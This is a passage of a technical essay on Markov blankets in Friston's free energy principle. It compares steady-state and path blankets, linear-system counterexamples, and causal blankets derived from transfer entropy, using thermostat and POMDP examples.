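To express the extra information in bits, write h(q) for the uncertainty of a bit that takes one of its values with probability q. Two reports of the same bit disagree with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The uncertainty about M given S is therefore h(0.32), or about 0.90 bits. Once we know E as well, S tells us nothing more about M, and the uncertainty is h(0.2), or about 0.72 bits. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

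I(M; E | S) = h(0.32) − h(0.2) ≈ 0.18 bits

S would be a steady-state blanket only if this were zero. The heated room with a noisy thermometer failed in the same way.

The failure does not depend on when the snapshot is taken. If M stored the last two readings, it would still share 0.18 bits with E given S, even after every update. A better memory makes the failure larger. If M keeps a tally of all past readings, it eventually identifies E almost perfectly, and the shared information rises towards 0.72 bits, which is all the uncertainty about E that remains given S. A POMDP agent needs a similar running summary, called a belief, to act well. The agent gets further from having a steady-state blanket as its belief tracks the hidden state more accurately.

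Rosas and colleagues state the problem in general form, and they credit their co-author Martin Biehl's collaborator Nathaniel Virgo with noticing it first.

 
If S and A form a steady-state blanket, then

I(M; E) ≤ I(M; S, A)

Under the blanket condition, the inside (M) can carry no more information about the outside (E) than it shares with its own blanket (S and A) at that moment. This is because M cannot share more information with E alone than with E, S and A together, and E adds nothing about M once S and A are known, so what M shares with all three is just I(M; S, A). The remembering agent violates this limit, since M shares about 0.28 bits with E but only about 0.10 bits with S. Rosas and colleagues observe that the condition rules out old memories that no current sensation causes and that cause no current action.

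Actions can help separate the memory M from E, but only by revealing the memory. Suppose the agent announces its stored reading at every step, so that A equals M. Knowing A then means knowing M, so M provides no further information about E. But this works only for what the agent is currently expressing, and most of what an animal remembers has no visible effect at any given moment.

### The history as a blanket

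The same agent does have a path blanket. Its memory only copies its readings with a delay, so the history of S determines the history of M, except for what M contained at the start. Given the history of S, E therefore adds no information about M.

This holds for POMDPs in general, provided that the memory and the hidden state start out independent or that we know their initial values. For two steps, the joint distribution of all the variables is a product of two brackets:

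[ p(e₁) p(s₁ | e₁) p(e₂ | e₁, a₁) p(s₂ | e₂) ] × [ p(m₁ | s₁) p(a₁ | m₁) p(m₂ | m₁, a₁, s₂) p(a₂ | m₂) ]

The first bracket doesn't contain the memory and the second doesn't contain the hidden state, so the histories of E and M are independent given all the observations and actions. Summing the first bracket over the hidden states gives the environment part of the previous factorisation, and summing the second over the memory gives the policy part. The path blanket and the split into environment and policy therefore both follow from the product of these two brackets.

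In *Embracing sensorimotor history*, a commentary on Friston's theory, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue that there is rarely reason to expect the inside and the outside to be independent given only the current sensory and active states, and often reason to expect them to be dependent. Given the whole sensorimotor history, however, they are independent under mild assumptions. Rosas and colleagues had already proved a similar result for causal blankets, which they construct from data. They assume that the next values of the inside and the outside are independent of each other given the past.

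### Can a system with a blanket remember?

Parr, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and Markov Blankets*, defend the steady-state blanket but accept that it seems to create a paradox. If the cells of the retina were a blanket between the brain and what it sees, we should forget everything outside our field of view as soon as we closed our eyes. They answer that a system has a steady-state distribution but is never "at" it. The steady state describes what we should expect once the starting point no longer matters. Taking a past observation into account sets a new starting point, and the blanket condition need not hold until the effects of that starting point have worn off. Memory is then a temporary departure from the blanket, although they allow that some departures last for years.

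One example is a system of one external, one blanket and one internal variable, whose steady state has a Markov blanket. The system starts from that steady state, except that the blanket variable is known almost exactly, as if someone had just measured it. The internal and external variables then become dependent given the current blanket, and this dependence oscillates as it decays. It lasts longer when the noise and the pull back towards probable states are weak. Stronger solenoidal flow sends the system on a longer route back to the steady state, but the system also moves faster, so how long the dependence lasts hardly changes. A version with discrete states shows the same kind of temporary dependence.

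The examples from Parr and colleagues show that a steady-state blanket is compatible with some memory. They may not answer Rosas and colleagues, who object that a remembering system may have no steady-state blanket to return to, because the examples have the blanket built into their steady state. The fixed bit may seem an unfair test of this objection, since a system with an unchanging hidden state never forgets its starting point. If E instead flips with a probability of 10% at each step, the system approaches a single steady state from any starting point. The stored reading is then a little out of date, but M and E still share about 0.11 bits given S. This dependence persists in the steady state because each new reading brings fresh information about E into memory.

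The same problem affects the paper's main psychological example. A participant sees a stimulus, waits while the screen is blank, and then has to give a response that depends on the stimulus. Parr and colleagues treat the stimulus as a new starting point, the correct response as the external state, and the brain activity that guides the response as internal. By the next trial the old stimulus no longer matters, and they regard the blanket as restored. But a moment picked at random from a long series of trials will often fall within a delay, when the brain holds information about the correct response that neither the blank screen nor the participant's behaviour reveals. If the steady state is meant to describe the whole series, it includes this dependence between internal and external states.

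Parr and colleagues acknowledge that their continuous examples are limited to linear systems in which each part has only one dimension. They also point out that a system with an action–perception cycle often needs separate sensory and active states, so its blanket must have at least two dimensions. Their examples therefore don't show how the division between S and A bears on memory.

### Agents that do not observe their own actions

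The path blanket leaves some freedom in how the agent uses its interface, which recent work explores. For example, the arrow from A to M is optional. It lets the agent keep a record of its own actions, much as an animal's nervous system may keep a copy of the motor commands it sends out (an efference copy). Otherwise, the agent may have to work out its past actions from its observations.

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* compares the two designs. In this literature, a "policy" is a planned sequence of actions, whereas in the POMDP definition above it is a rule that maps memory to action. Action-aware agents know which actions they took and only have to plan ahead. Action-unaware agents must first infer from past observations which policy they have probably been following. In the 2025 paper's simulations of two grid-world navigation tasks, action-unaware agents performed comparably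 to action-aware ones despite this severe disadvantage.

The action-unaware agent lacks the arrow A → M, so its actions affect its memory only through the hidden state and the observations, much as in Friston's "strange" particles. Both designs satisfy the four equations, and both need A in the path blanket because the memory still influences the hidden state through A. Their comparable performance suggests that the missing arrow matters less for behaviour than one might expect, at least in small worlds where an action has visible consequences.

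### Agents made of the same stuff as the world

It seems odd to assume that an agent chooses its actions freely when it is part of the world it acts on. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) start from a single large process and ask when a part of it behaves like an agent facing a POMDP. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours.

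They define the boundary of a finite block of cells as the other cells we need to know to compute the block's next state. They call the block together with its boundary a boundaried Markov process. A single cell's boundary is its eight neighbours. To predict the cell two steps ahead, we need the 24 cells around it, because influence spreads one cell per step. The boundary therefore tends to grow with the number of steps.

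An embedded agent is an automaton that the process simulates. It has an input, an output, an internal state, and two rules, one that updates the internal state and one that produces the output. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input coincides with the boundary of the internal state for some number of steps, then the automaton's environment is a POMDP and the automaton acts as a policy with memory. Their process is deterministic, so the agent's actions follow from the same rules as everything else. The POMDP description still applies, which suggests that "free choice" is a feature of the description and not necessarily of the world.

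Unlike a divided blanket, the boundary Lewandowski and colleagues use is defined only by what influences the block, not by what the block influences in return. In the Game of Life, neighbours influence each other. A cell just outside a block responds both to the block and to the cells beyond it, so the ring around the block consists of mixed variables. Lewandowski and colleagues take the division into input and output from the definition of the automaton rather than deriving it from the boundary, and where to draw the agent's edge is still a choice.

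### Sensor settings that belong to the agent

What an agent observes may depend on what it has decided, as when an animal turns its eyes or a robot refocuses its camera. In the working draft *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) argues that the usual notation for POMDPs hides such details inside the transition and observation probabilities. He splits the settings of each sensor and actuator into a part that the agent controls and a part that the environment controls. For sensing, the agent might control a search query, while the environment controls whether an object blocks the view. For acting, the agent might control the mode of a gripper, while the environment controls whether the agent has permission to proceed.

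Csaky also uses directed information to derive a limit on the total flow through the interface. If all dependence between the actions and the observations passes through a record of at most b bits, the mutual information between the two sequences cannot exceed b. The inward and outward flows add up to this mutual information, so a large outward flow through a narrow interface leaves less room for incoming evidence. These flows are statistical, though, and as in the covered coin example, outward flow does not prove that an action had an effect.

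The labels also depend on how we treat the sensor settings. In Csaky's model, the agent's memory determines these settings, which help determine the next observation. If we leave the settings out, M appears to influence S directly, which the four equations forbid. If we count them as actions, M influences A and A influences S, both of which the equations permit. This is reasonable because the settings are like the muscles that turn an eye. Those muscles are active states, and the image on the retina is a sensory state that depends on both the muscles and the scene.

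Actuators raise the opposite problem. In Csaky's model, the effect of an action depends on the intended action, the agent's settings and the state of the environment. If A stands for the effect, E influences A directly, as it did when A stood for a radiator's heat output. If A stands for the intended action and the agent's settings, the environment's contribution is part of the transition probabilities, and A remains active. Standard POMDPs implicitly use the second interpretation, because they define an action as what the agent chooses, regardless of its effect.

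## One-way influence in systems at steady state

The evenly balanced heated room has both one-way arrows and a steady-state blanket, but a noisier thermometer destroys the blanket. Friston's 2013 paper assumed that the arrows produce the blanket. Several groups later checked this assumption for linear systems, which can be solved exactly, and found that it fails. The arrows and the blanket can coexist only if the circulating part of the system's motion meets a special condition. Friston and his collaborators have since moved to path blankets, which the four equations guarantee.

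### A condition without a direction

The condition for a steady-state blanket stays the same if we swap E and M. It also stays the same if we swap S and A, because it only uses the two together. We therefore cannot use it to determine which way influence runs.

The drift specifies which states influence which. The drift and the steady state might still constrain each other so tightly that the right pattern of influence always implies a Markov blanket. We need a formula relating the two to find out.

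### Noise, circulation and drift

In a linear system, the drift of each variable is a weighted sum of all the variables, measured as deviations from their averages. The weights form the drift matrix J, whose entry J_XY is the influence of Y on X. The noise matrix Γ contains half the rate at which noise adds variance to each variable and is diagonal if the noise is independent. Σ is the steady-state covariance matrix, and U is its inverse, the precision matrix.

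The drift changes the covariances at a rate JΣ + ΣJᵀ, where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. The noise adds 2Γ. In a steady state the two cancel:

JΣ + ΣJᵀ = −2Γ

The second term on the left is the transpose of the first. The symmetric part of JΣ must therefore be −Γ, and whatever is left over changes sign when we transpose it. Call the leftover −Q. Then JΣ = −(Γ + Q), and multiplying by U gives

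J = −(Γ + Q) U

Q is the solenoidal part, which makes the system circulate among equally probable states. Any Q that changes sign under transposition gives a drift with the same steady state, so the steady state contains no information about Q.

Suppose now that there is no circulation and the noise is independent. Then

- J_XY = −Γ_X U_XY
- J_YX = −Γ_Y U_XY

With independent noise and no circulation, two variables either influence each other or have no influence in either direction. The two influences can differ in strength if the variables' noise levels differ, but we can always choose units that make them equal. With independent noise, one-way influence therefore requires circulation.

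This has an awkward consequence for the four equations. They forbid the arrow from E to A, so without circulation there is no arrow from A to E. They also forbid the arrow from M to S, so there is none from S to M. Only mutual links between neighbours remain, in a chain:

E – S – A – M

The chain has a steady-state blanket because J_EM = 0 now implies U_EM = 0. But the thermometer can influence the controller only through the heater, and the heater can influence the room only through the thermometer. At equilibrium, the four equations therefore guarantee a blanket but rule out the perception–action loop.

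### Running time backwards

A small example shows how little the steady state reveals about direction. Let x drift back towards zero and let y follow x, each with a noise strength of Γ = 1:

- dx = −x dt + noise
- dy = (x − y) dt + noise

Here x influences y, but y does not influence x. In the steady state, x has variance 1, y has variance 1.5, and their covariance is 0.5.

Now film the system and play the film backwards. Every frame is still there, so the variances and covariance are the same as before. What changes is which frame comes next. For two nearby moments, reversal swaps the earlier values with the later ones, which turns JΣ into its transpose. The reversed drift matrix is therefore −(Γ − Q)U, or equivalently −J − 2ΓU:

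| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| **y** | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Each variable now influences the other. The entry of 0.8 appears because y holds information about x's recent values in the original film, so in the reversed film y helps to predict x's next value. Without circulation, Q is zero and the two films have the same drift matrix.

In the heated room, the arrows run from E to S to M to A and back to E. The same formula gives a reversed room with arrows from E to A to M to S and back to E, with the same strengths. The room temperature now influences the heater, which influences the controller, so the heater is sensory and the thermometer is active. The steady state and its blanket are the same in both rooms. From undated snapshots, we could therefore confirm that S and A form a blanket, but we couldn't tell which of them is sensory.

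### Neither condition implies the other

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, pointed out that Friston and his collaborators had used the name "Markov blanket" for two different conditions. The 2013 paper used the four equations, and later work used conditional independence in the steady state. The critique proved by counterexample that neither condition implies the other.

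In the first counterexample, every variable returns to its average at a rate of 1, all eight permitted arrows have a strength of −2/3, and the noise is the same as in the heated room. The four equations hold exactly, but E and M have a partial correlation of about 0.15 given S and A. In the second counterexample, the eight permitted arrows have a strength of −1/2 and the four forbidden arrows have a strength of about −0.08. The steady state still has an exact blanket because the effects of the forbidden arrows cancel those of the permitted ones.

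Friston and his collaborators had by then connected the two conditions by also assuming that there is no circulation between any two of the four groups. They wanted this because they describe the internal and active states as moving downhill on a surface that measures improbability, and circulation between groups adds sideways terms to that motion. But Biehl and colleagues showed that under this assumption, as at equilibrium, influence between groups becomes mutual and only the chain remains, even if each group circulates within itself. They conclude that it is "questionable" whether S and A can still count as sensory inputs and as influence on the outside world.

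This objection is decisive against the assumption as just stated. Biehl and colleagues also apply it to a weaker assumption from Friston's 2019 monograph, which still allows S and A to circulate with each other, and there the argument seems to go wrong. Take the following system, with the heated room's noise:

- rate of change of E = −E + ½S + ½A + ω_E
- rate of change of S = E − S − A + ω_S
- rate of change of A = S − A − M + ω_A
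- rate of change of M = ½S − ½A − M + ω_M

This system obeys the four equations. One can check with J = −(Γ + Q)U that it has exactly the same steady state as the heated room, including the blanket, and that its only circulation is between S and A. Yet S influences M and A influences E, with no direct influence in the reverse direction in either case. The proof treats each pair of groups separately, which is valid only if neither group in the pair circulates with a third.

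Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied to an early version of the critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. According to Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, the reply relaxes the extra assumption in a different way. It allows circulation between E and S and between A and M, but not between the outer half (E and S) and the inner half (A and M). Friston and colleagues also say that the dynamics can be interpreted as inference only on average. Aguilera and colleagues object that it is unclear how the relaxed version leads to the minimisation of free energy, which was the reason for restricting circulation.

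### How special are the systems that have both?

Aguilera and colleagues then studied how general the required conditions are, using linear systems in which every variable returns to its average at the same rate, the noise is independent and equally strong everywhere, and the variables influence each other weakly. They left the strength of each influence as a free parameter and expanded the precision matrix in powers of these strengths, so their results are formulas rather than frequencies from a random sample.

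To first order, every system that obeys the four equations has a blanket. To second order, with the heated room's rates and noise,

U_EM ≈ −¼ (J_ES J_MS + J_EA J_MA)

The first product is nonzero when S influences both E and M, and the second is nonzero when A does. Conditioning on a common cause normally makes its effects independent, but E and M respond to what S was over the recent past, and we condition only on its present value. If S influences E and M equally and there are no other arrows, conditioning on the present value of S removes exactly half of the covariance between E and M.

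The two products can cancel, but only for particular combinations of strengths. Both are also zero in a circular loop like the heated room, where S does not influence E and A does not influence M. Aguilera and colleagues add that circular loops generally lose their blanket when the influences are stronger. The heated room keeps its blanket only because its four arrows are equally strong. Doubling the heater's effect on the room gives E and M a partial correlation of about −0.04.

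They also examined the assumption that there is no circulation between any of the four groups. Like Biehl and colleagues, they found that this assumption removes the arrows from A to E and from S to M and makes all other influences between groups symmetric. They conclude that the conditions hold only in a "very narrow space of parameters", and that systems that meet them lack the asymmetries between perception and action that we expect of living things. The two faces of a cell membrane, for instance, differ, and organisms use such differences to regulate exchange with their surroundings.

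We can make "narrow" more precise by counting parameters. With one variable in each group and the noise fixed, the four equations leave twelve numbers to choose: four rates of return and the strengths of eight arrows. Each further condition reduces this:

| Added to the four equations | Numbers left to choose | Can S → M and A → E be one-way? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | Yes |
| A steady-state blanket | 11 | Yes |
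| Circulation only within E–S and within A–M | 9 | Yes |
| Circulation only between S and A | 8 | Yes |
| No circulation | 7 | No |

The blanket holds in every row except the first. Requiring it adds one equation, so the systems with an exact blanket form a surface in the space of all systems that obey the four equations. Twelve numbers picked at random from a smooth distribution would land on that surface with probability zero. With several variables in each group, the blanket requires one such equation for every pair of an external and an internal variable.

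The table also shows that exact steady-state blankets are exceptional among linear systems with these arrows. But the symmetry between perception and action follows from forbidding circulation between all four groups, which a blanket doesn't require. The argument about living things is therefore strong against the older form of Friston's theory and weaker against the relaxed one.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept the results but deny that they undermine the free energy principle. Their comment mostly concerns a separate part of the critique, about whether the average rate of change of a state describes how its average changes.

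### Exact conditions for a blanket

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, replied by working out when missing arrows do produce a blanket. Suppose that M does not influence E. With one variable in each group, their condition says that E and M are independent given S and A exactly when

Q_ES U_SM + Q_EA U_AM + Q_EM U_MM = 0

Each term is the circulation between E and another variable, multiplied by that variable's entry with M in the precision matrix. In the heated room, the three terms are −½, −½ and 1. They sum to zero only because these large values cancel, which is why modest changes to the room destroy its blanket.

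The condition becomes much simpler if circulation stays within the two halves, as in the reply by Friston, Da Costa and Parr. Then Q_EA and Q_EM are zero, and only Q_ES U_SM = 0 remains. Heins and Da Costa present this as a further requirement, but in a linear system it follows from what they have already assumed. The influence of M on the outer half is

J_(E,S),M = −(Γ + Q)_(E,S) U_(E,S),M

The four equations make the left side zero. The matrix (Γ + Q)_(E,S) is invertible because the noise affects every variable, so U_EM and U_SM must both be zero. The same argument, applied to the influence of E on the inner half, gives U_EA = 0. The blanket is therefore guaranteed if the four equations hold and no circulation crosses between the halves.

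One-way influence survives in these systems. Here is an example, again with the heated room's noise:

- rate of change of E = −1.5E + 0.5A + ω_E
- rate of change of S = 2E − 2.5S + A + ω_S
- rate of change of A = S − 2.5A + 2M + ω_A
- rate of change of M = 0.5S − 1.5M + ω_M

The arrows form the usual loop from E to S to M to A and back to E, plus a mutual link between S and A. The precision matrix has 2 on the diagonal, −1 between neighbours in the chain E–S–A–M, and zeros elsewhere. A influences E directly, but A and E are independent given S and M. The nested definition relies on this sparse coupling, and it works here, giving A as the first layer outward from M and S as the second.

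The formula for J gives J_EA = −Q_ES U_SA, so A can influence E only if S and A remain dependent given the other variables. The example also has positive feedback, because a rise in E eventually leads to a further rise in E. With one variable in each group, the loop's feedback is always positive if circulation stays within the halves, S does not act back on E, and A does not act back on M. A thermostat needs negative feedback, so with circulation confined this way, S would have to act back on E or A back on M. The heated room has neither return influence, but its circulation crosses between the halves.

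Heins and Da Costa also answer the charge that suitable systems are rare. They point out that rarity depends on which systems we expect to meet. If interactions in nature are local, both Q and the precision matrix will contain mostly zeros when there are many variables. The sums in their conditions will then usually consist of products with a zero factor, so blankets should be common.

This is a fair point about probability, since real organisms aren't drawn from a smooth distribution over drift matrices. But much of the argument's conclusion is built into its premise, because a blanket consists of zeros in the precision matrix and the argument starts with a precision matrix that is mostly zeros. Local arrows alone don't justify this premise, because dependence can spread around a loop to variables with no arrow between them. Heins and Da Costa leave it to future work to check the assumption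 in realistic models. They agree with Aguilera and colleagues that, in general, influence has no straightforward relationship to conditional independence.

Their derivation also covers some nonlinear systems with a Gaussian steady state, in which the circulation can vary with the system's state. If the circulation between two variables depends on a third, extra terms appear in the drift and missing arrows may no longer imply independence. Heins and Da Costa suggest that interactions between neighbouring cells or animals may avoid this problem, because they depend mainly on the cells or animals involved.

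### Two nonlinear tests

Commenting on the dispute, Friston said that linear models describe living systems poorly. Heins then joined Aguilera and two others to test nonlinear systems in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*.

Equilibrium is the easy case because a system's probability distribution then depends on its energy. If the inside and the outside do not interact directly, the energy is a sum of two parts, one involving only the inside and the blanket, the other only the blanket and the outside. Adding energies corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the distribution factorises once we fix the blanket. This also holds for nonlinear systems.

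Their first test away from equilibrium used an Ising model, a network of units that each take the value +1 or −1. At each step one unit updates, with probabilities that depend on a weighted sum of the others. The network had only six units, so the researchers could calculate its steady state exactly, which they did for 10,000 sets of random weights at a range of temperatures. They also measured entropy production, the statistical distance between a system's behavior forward and backward in time. When the units in each pair influenced each other equally, entropy production and the conditional mutual information between inside and outside were both zero. When the influences were unequal, both quantities rose together, especially near a transition between order and disorder.

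The pattern fits the linear theory, in which one-way influence, circulation and the difference between the forward and reversed films go together. But it is only a tendency, because the heated room has an exact blanket even though it looks quite different when time runs backwards.

The second test used two coupled Lorenz systems, each a three-variable model with chaotic behaviour. The blanket consisted of one variable from each system, and these two variables influenced each other. An earlier paper by Friston, Heins and others had found a blanket in the same model after approximating its steady state by a Gaussian. When the new study estimated the distribution directly from ten million simulated runs, the conditional mutual information between inside and outside was clearly above zero, whereas it was close to zero for two uncoupled systems.

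In the coupled Lorenz systems, the arrows already form a chain, E–S–A–M, with mutual links. Equilibrium implies such a chain, but the chain can also occur without equilibrium, in which case it does not guarantee a blanket. Both tests involve only six variables, so they do not rule out the suggestion that blankets become more common in large systems.

### From states to histories

A path blanket avoids these difficulties, because it conditions on the whole histories of S and A. The proof from the four equations resembles the one for the POMDP. Divide time into very short steps and write a prime for the value at the next step. Because the noise terms are independent, the probability of the next state is a product:

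p(E′ | E, S, A) p(S′ | E, S, A) × p(A′ | S, A, M) p(M′ | S, A, M)

The first two factors do not contain M, and the last two do not contain E. The product over all steps therefore splits into one bracket without M and one without E, as in the POMDP. So the histories of E and M are independent given those of S and A, provided that we know the initial values of E and M or that they are independent given the initial values of S and A. Letting the steps shrink to zero gives the result for continuous time.

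The argument depends on all four arrows being absent. An arrow from M to S, for example, would put M into the second factor, and the product would no longer separate. The argument also requires that no single disturbance affects both halves. A fluctuation in the mains voltage that affected both the thermometer and the controller would make their noise dependent. Disturbances shared within one half don't affect the argument.

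No other conditions are needed. The drift can be nonlinear, all eight permitted arrows can be present, and circulation can link any of the groups. The first counterexample from Biehl and colleagues has a path blanket but no steady-state blanket, because E and M have a partial correlation of 0.15 given the present S and A. The argument needs only the histories up to any given moment.

The path blanket is as symmetric as the steady-state blanket. If S's and A's histories separate E from M, they also separate M from E. They still do if we play the recordings backwards, although S and A swap labels in the reversed heated room. Instead, we identify the sensory variable from the drift, which we can estimate from recordings if we know which way time runs.

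### What the steady-state claim provided

One disadvantage of giving up the steady-state blanket is that a path blanket is harder to test. A steady-state blanket concerns the variables' values at a single moment, so for Gaussian variables we can test it by estimating one covariance matrix from observations in any order. To test a path blanket, we need continuous recordings and have to condition on far more values. With one sensory and one active variable recorded at 100 moments, we have to hold 200 values fixed instead of two. The amount of data required soon becomes unmanageable without a model of the dynamics.

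Losing the steady-state blanket also affects the interpretation of internal states as beliefs. With such a blanket, the current S and A determine the probabilities of the external states E, and the current M adds no information. Friston and his collaborators can then pair the most likely internal state for each blanket state with the most likely external state, and say that the first represents the second. Aguilera and colleagues note that in linear systems this pairing doesn't need a blanket, as long as certain blocks of the covariance matrix are invertible. But without a blanket, M may contain information about E that the current S and A lack, and the pairing leaves that information out. The natural replacement is a belief based on the whole history of S and A, like that of a POMDP agent.

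In his 2013 paper, Friston started from the existence of a boundary and hoped to derive sensory and active states from it. The proof above instead starts from the four equations, which already contain the division, and derives the separation of inside from outside. A path blanket therefore follows from the labels and can't independently justify them.

Finally, the steady state was supposed to represent a thing's persistence, but a path blanket is unrelated to persistence. If an electrician wires the heated room's controller backwards, it turns the heater up when the room is warm. The loop then exactly offsets the tendency of the four variables to return to their averages, and the temperature wanders further and further without ever reaching a steady state. The thermometer and the heater still form a path blanket and keep the same labels.

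## Finding sensory and active variables from data

The four equations guarantee a path blanket only once someone has decided which variables are sensory and which are active. Rosas and colleagues work out these labels from recordings. Their causal blanket starts from a bipartition of the system into two processes, X and Y, and extracts from each the part that helps to predict the other. Every bipartition has a causal blanket, so having one does not show that X is an agent. Two other algorithms search for the boundary, one in brain scans and one in simulated physical systems. The brain-scan algorithm produces labels that mostly reflect distance, and the other does not divide the boundary into sensory and active variables.

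### Grouping histories by their forecasts

Suppose a scientist has measured X and Y so often that she knows the probability of every next step after every history. X is the candidate agent and Y the candidate environment. Write x for a history of X up to the present, y for a history of Y, and x⁺ and y⁺ for their next values. Three steps give the active variable:

1. For each history x, find the probabilities p(y⁺ | x, y) for every y.
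2. Put two histories x and x′ in the same group if p(y⁺ | x, y) = p(y⁺ | x′, y) for every y and every y⁺.
3. Let A be the group that contains X's actual history.

The active variable A keeps only the information in X's past that helps predict Y's next value. Repeating the same steps with X and Y swapped gives the sensory variable S.

Two histories belong in the same group only if their forecasts agree for every y. For example, a heater's frost setting may make no difference in a mild room, but histories with the setting on and off still belong in different groups because they lead to different forecasts in a freezing room.

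The idea comes from computational mechanics, which compresses a process's past by merging all histories that have the same forecast. It resembles the earlier method of redrawing the boundary, where a variable became sensory or active if one of its arrows crossed between the two halves, but it uses forecasts instead of arrows. A can be any function of X's history, such as a running average, and need not be one of the measured variables. M is whatever remains of X, and E is whatever remains of Y, although Rosas and colleagues leave the details of separating these remainders to a later paper.

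The construction does not require a steady state or a Markov process. If the system obeys a discrete version of the four equations, and every influence they permit actually has an effect, the grouping recovers the original S and A.

### A controller with four states

Let X be a controller consisting of a one-bit memory and a heater, and let Y be a room that is either cold or warm. All of them update together. The memory stores the room's present state. A relay reads the old memory and switches the heater on if it contains "cold" and off if it contains "warm", but it does the opposite one time in ten. The room's next state depends on its present state and on the heater, with these probabilities of being warm at the next step:

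| Controller now | Room cold now | Room warm now |
|---|---|---|
| Heater off, memory "cold" | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Heater off, memory "warm" | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Heater on, memory "cold" | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Heater on, memory "warm" | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The two "off" rows are identical, as are the two "on" rows, so only one of the controller's two bits affects the room's next state. Earlier history doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the present states of the controller and the room. The histories of X therefore fall into two groups, according to whether the heater is off or on, and A is the state of the heater.

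The other bit, the memory, is M. It affects the room only two steps later, after the relay has read it, and by then its effect is part of the heater's state.

In the other direction, a cold room and a warm room lead to different memories, so S is the state of the room. That is all of Y, so nothing is external. If Y also included the wall temperature, which affects the room but doesn't directly affect the controller's memory, the wall temperature would be E.

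### Existence and uniqueness

Rosas and colleagues prove that every pair of processes has a causal blanket and that it is unique up to renaming the groups. In one half of the proof, they show that the groups keep enough information. All histories in a group give the same forecast, so once someone knows the group and Y's history, the rest of X's history doesn't improve the forecast.

The other half shows that no adequate summary can be coarser. Suppose a summary merged two histories of X that give different forecasts for some history of Y. Knowing which of the two had occurred would then improve on the summary's forecast, so the summary would be inadequate. Every adequate summary must therefore keep the groups separate, though it may split them further. Any two adequate summaries that are as coarse as possible must group the histories in the same way.

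This works for A and S separately, but the paper is not careful enough when combining them. Its formal definition allows the blanket to be any joint function of the two histories. Suppose that X and Y are single bits and that each tends to copy the other's last value. S and A are then two separate bits, but a single bit recording whether X and Y match would also serve as a blanket, because it lets us work out X from Y and Y from X. This smaller blanket is neither sensory nor active. The result holds if we require A to come from X's history alone and S from Y's history alone.

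### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy measures how much one process helps to predict the other, beyond what the other's own history already reveals:

TE(X → Y) = I(history of X; next value of Y | history of Y)

Directed information, from the discussion of POMDPs, sums such terms over a whole record. Rosas and colleagues show that replacing the history of X with A does not change TE(X → Y), and replacing the history of Y with S does not change TE(Y → X), so the blanket preserves all the predictive information flowing in either direction.

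In the example, the flow from the room to the controller is about 0.74 bits per step. The memory copies the room exactly, so this flow equals the uncertainty about the room's state given the controller's history. The flow from the heater to the room is only about 0.055 bits, even though the heater has a large effect on the room. This is because the relay's setting usually matches the memory, which holds an earlier state of the room, so whether the heater is on can usually be guessed from the room's history.

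### What the blanket misses

The construction treats X's next value and Y's next value separately, so the blanket does not capture any correlation that remains between them after accounting for both histories.

To see how much it misses, compare the actual system with one in which each process depends only on its own past. The ratio of the two probabilities for the next step splits into three factors:

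p(x⁺, y⁺ | x, y) / [ p(x⁺ | x) p(y⁺ | y) ] =

{ p(x⁺, y⁺ | x, y) / [ p(x⁺ | x, y) p(y⁺ | x, y) ] } × { p(y⁺ | x, y) / p(y⁺ | y) } × { p(x⁺ | x, y) / p(x⁺ | x) }

The average logarithm of the left side is one measure of integrated information, meaning how far the whole departs from two parts that evolve independently. Averaging the logarithms on the right gives

integrated information = I(X⁺; Y⁺ | both histories) + TE(X → Y) + TE(Y → X)

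The blanket accounts for both transfer entropies but not for the remaining term, which we can call the synchronous remainder. In the controller example, the relay and the room have independent noise, so the remainder is zero and all of the integrated information, about 0.80 bits, comes from the transfer entropies.

The earlier result that the history of a causal blanket separates the histories of X and Y assumes that the remainder is zero at every step. When the remainder isn't zero, X and Y interact or covary in ways that S and A do not mediate. Rosas and colleagues conclude that such a system may fit the perception–action loop poorly, even though it still has a causal blanket.

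In an extreme case, X and Y both display the result of the same fresh coin toss at every step. Neither history helps predict anything, so every history falls into a single group and S and A are constants. Both transfer entropies are zero, but the remainder is one bit.

Rosas and colleagues offer two explanations for a large remainder. It may be an artefact, for instance of measuring too rarely, or it may reflect a constraint on the whole that neither part shows by itself. We cannot always tell which from the recordings alone. For example, suppose X and Y change at random but always preserve whether they match. If they start matching, they produce exactly the same record as the shared coin.

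### Prediction and intervention

A causal blanket gets its direction from the order of events, whereas the steady-state blanket has no direction. The past of X can help predict the future of Y even when the reverse isn't true. But as in the covered coin example, X can help predict Y without influencing it.

Suppose that the air pressure falls on half of all days, at random, and that it rains on the day after each fall and on no other day. X is a barometer's reading, Y is the rain, and the pressure itself is not recorded. Today's reading perfectly predicts tomorrow's rain, so TE(X → Y) is one bit and the reading is classified as an active variable. But turning the needle by hand would not cause rain, because the pressure is a hidden common cause that affects the barometer before it affects the rain.

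Rosas and colleagues say their groups have a counterfactual meaning only if the scientist observes the whole system. If some variables are hidden, the groups can show only causation in the sense of the economist Clive Granger, where X causes Y if X's past improves forecasts of Y.

Even when every variable is observed, one variable can influence another without improving predictions of it. Suppose the controller's relay stops making mistakes. The room's history then completely determines the heater's state, so the heater's state adds nothing to the forecast of the room. The transfer entropy from controller to room falls to zero, and the active variable found from the data becomes a constant. A perfectly reliable controller therefore appears to have no actions, even though the heater still warms the room as much as before.

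Experiments correct both mistakes. If we set the heater by tossing a coin, regardless of the memory, the transfer entropy from heater to room rises to about 0.15 bits. If we set the barometer's needle by tossing a coin, the transfer entropy from needle to rain falls from one bit to zero. Recordings of undisturbed behaviour cannot replace these experiments unless the agent's behaviour varies enough and we have independent grounds for ruling out hidden causes.

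### Why existence singles out nothing

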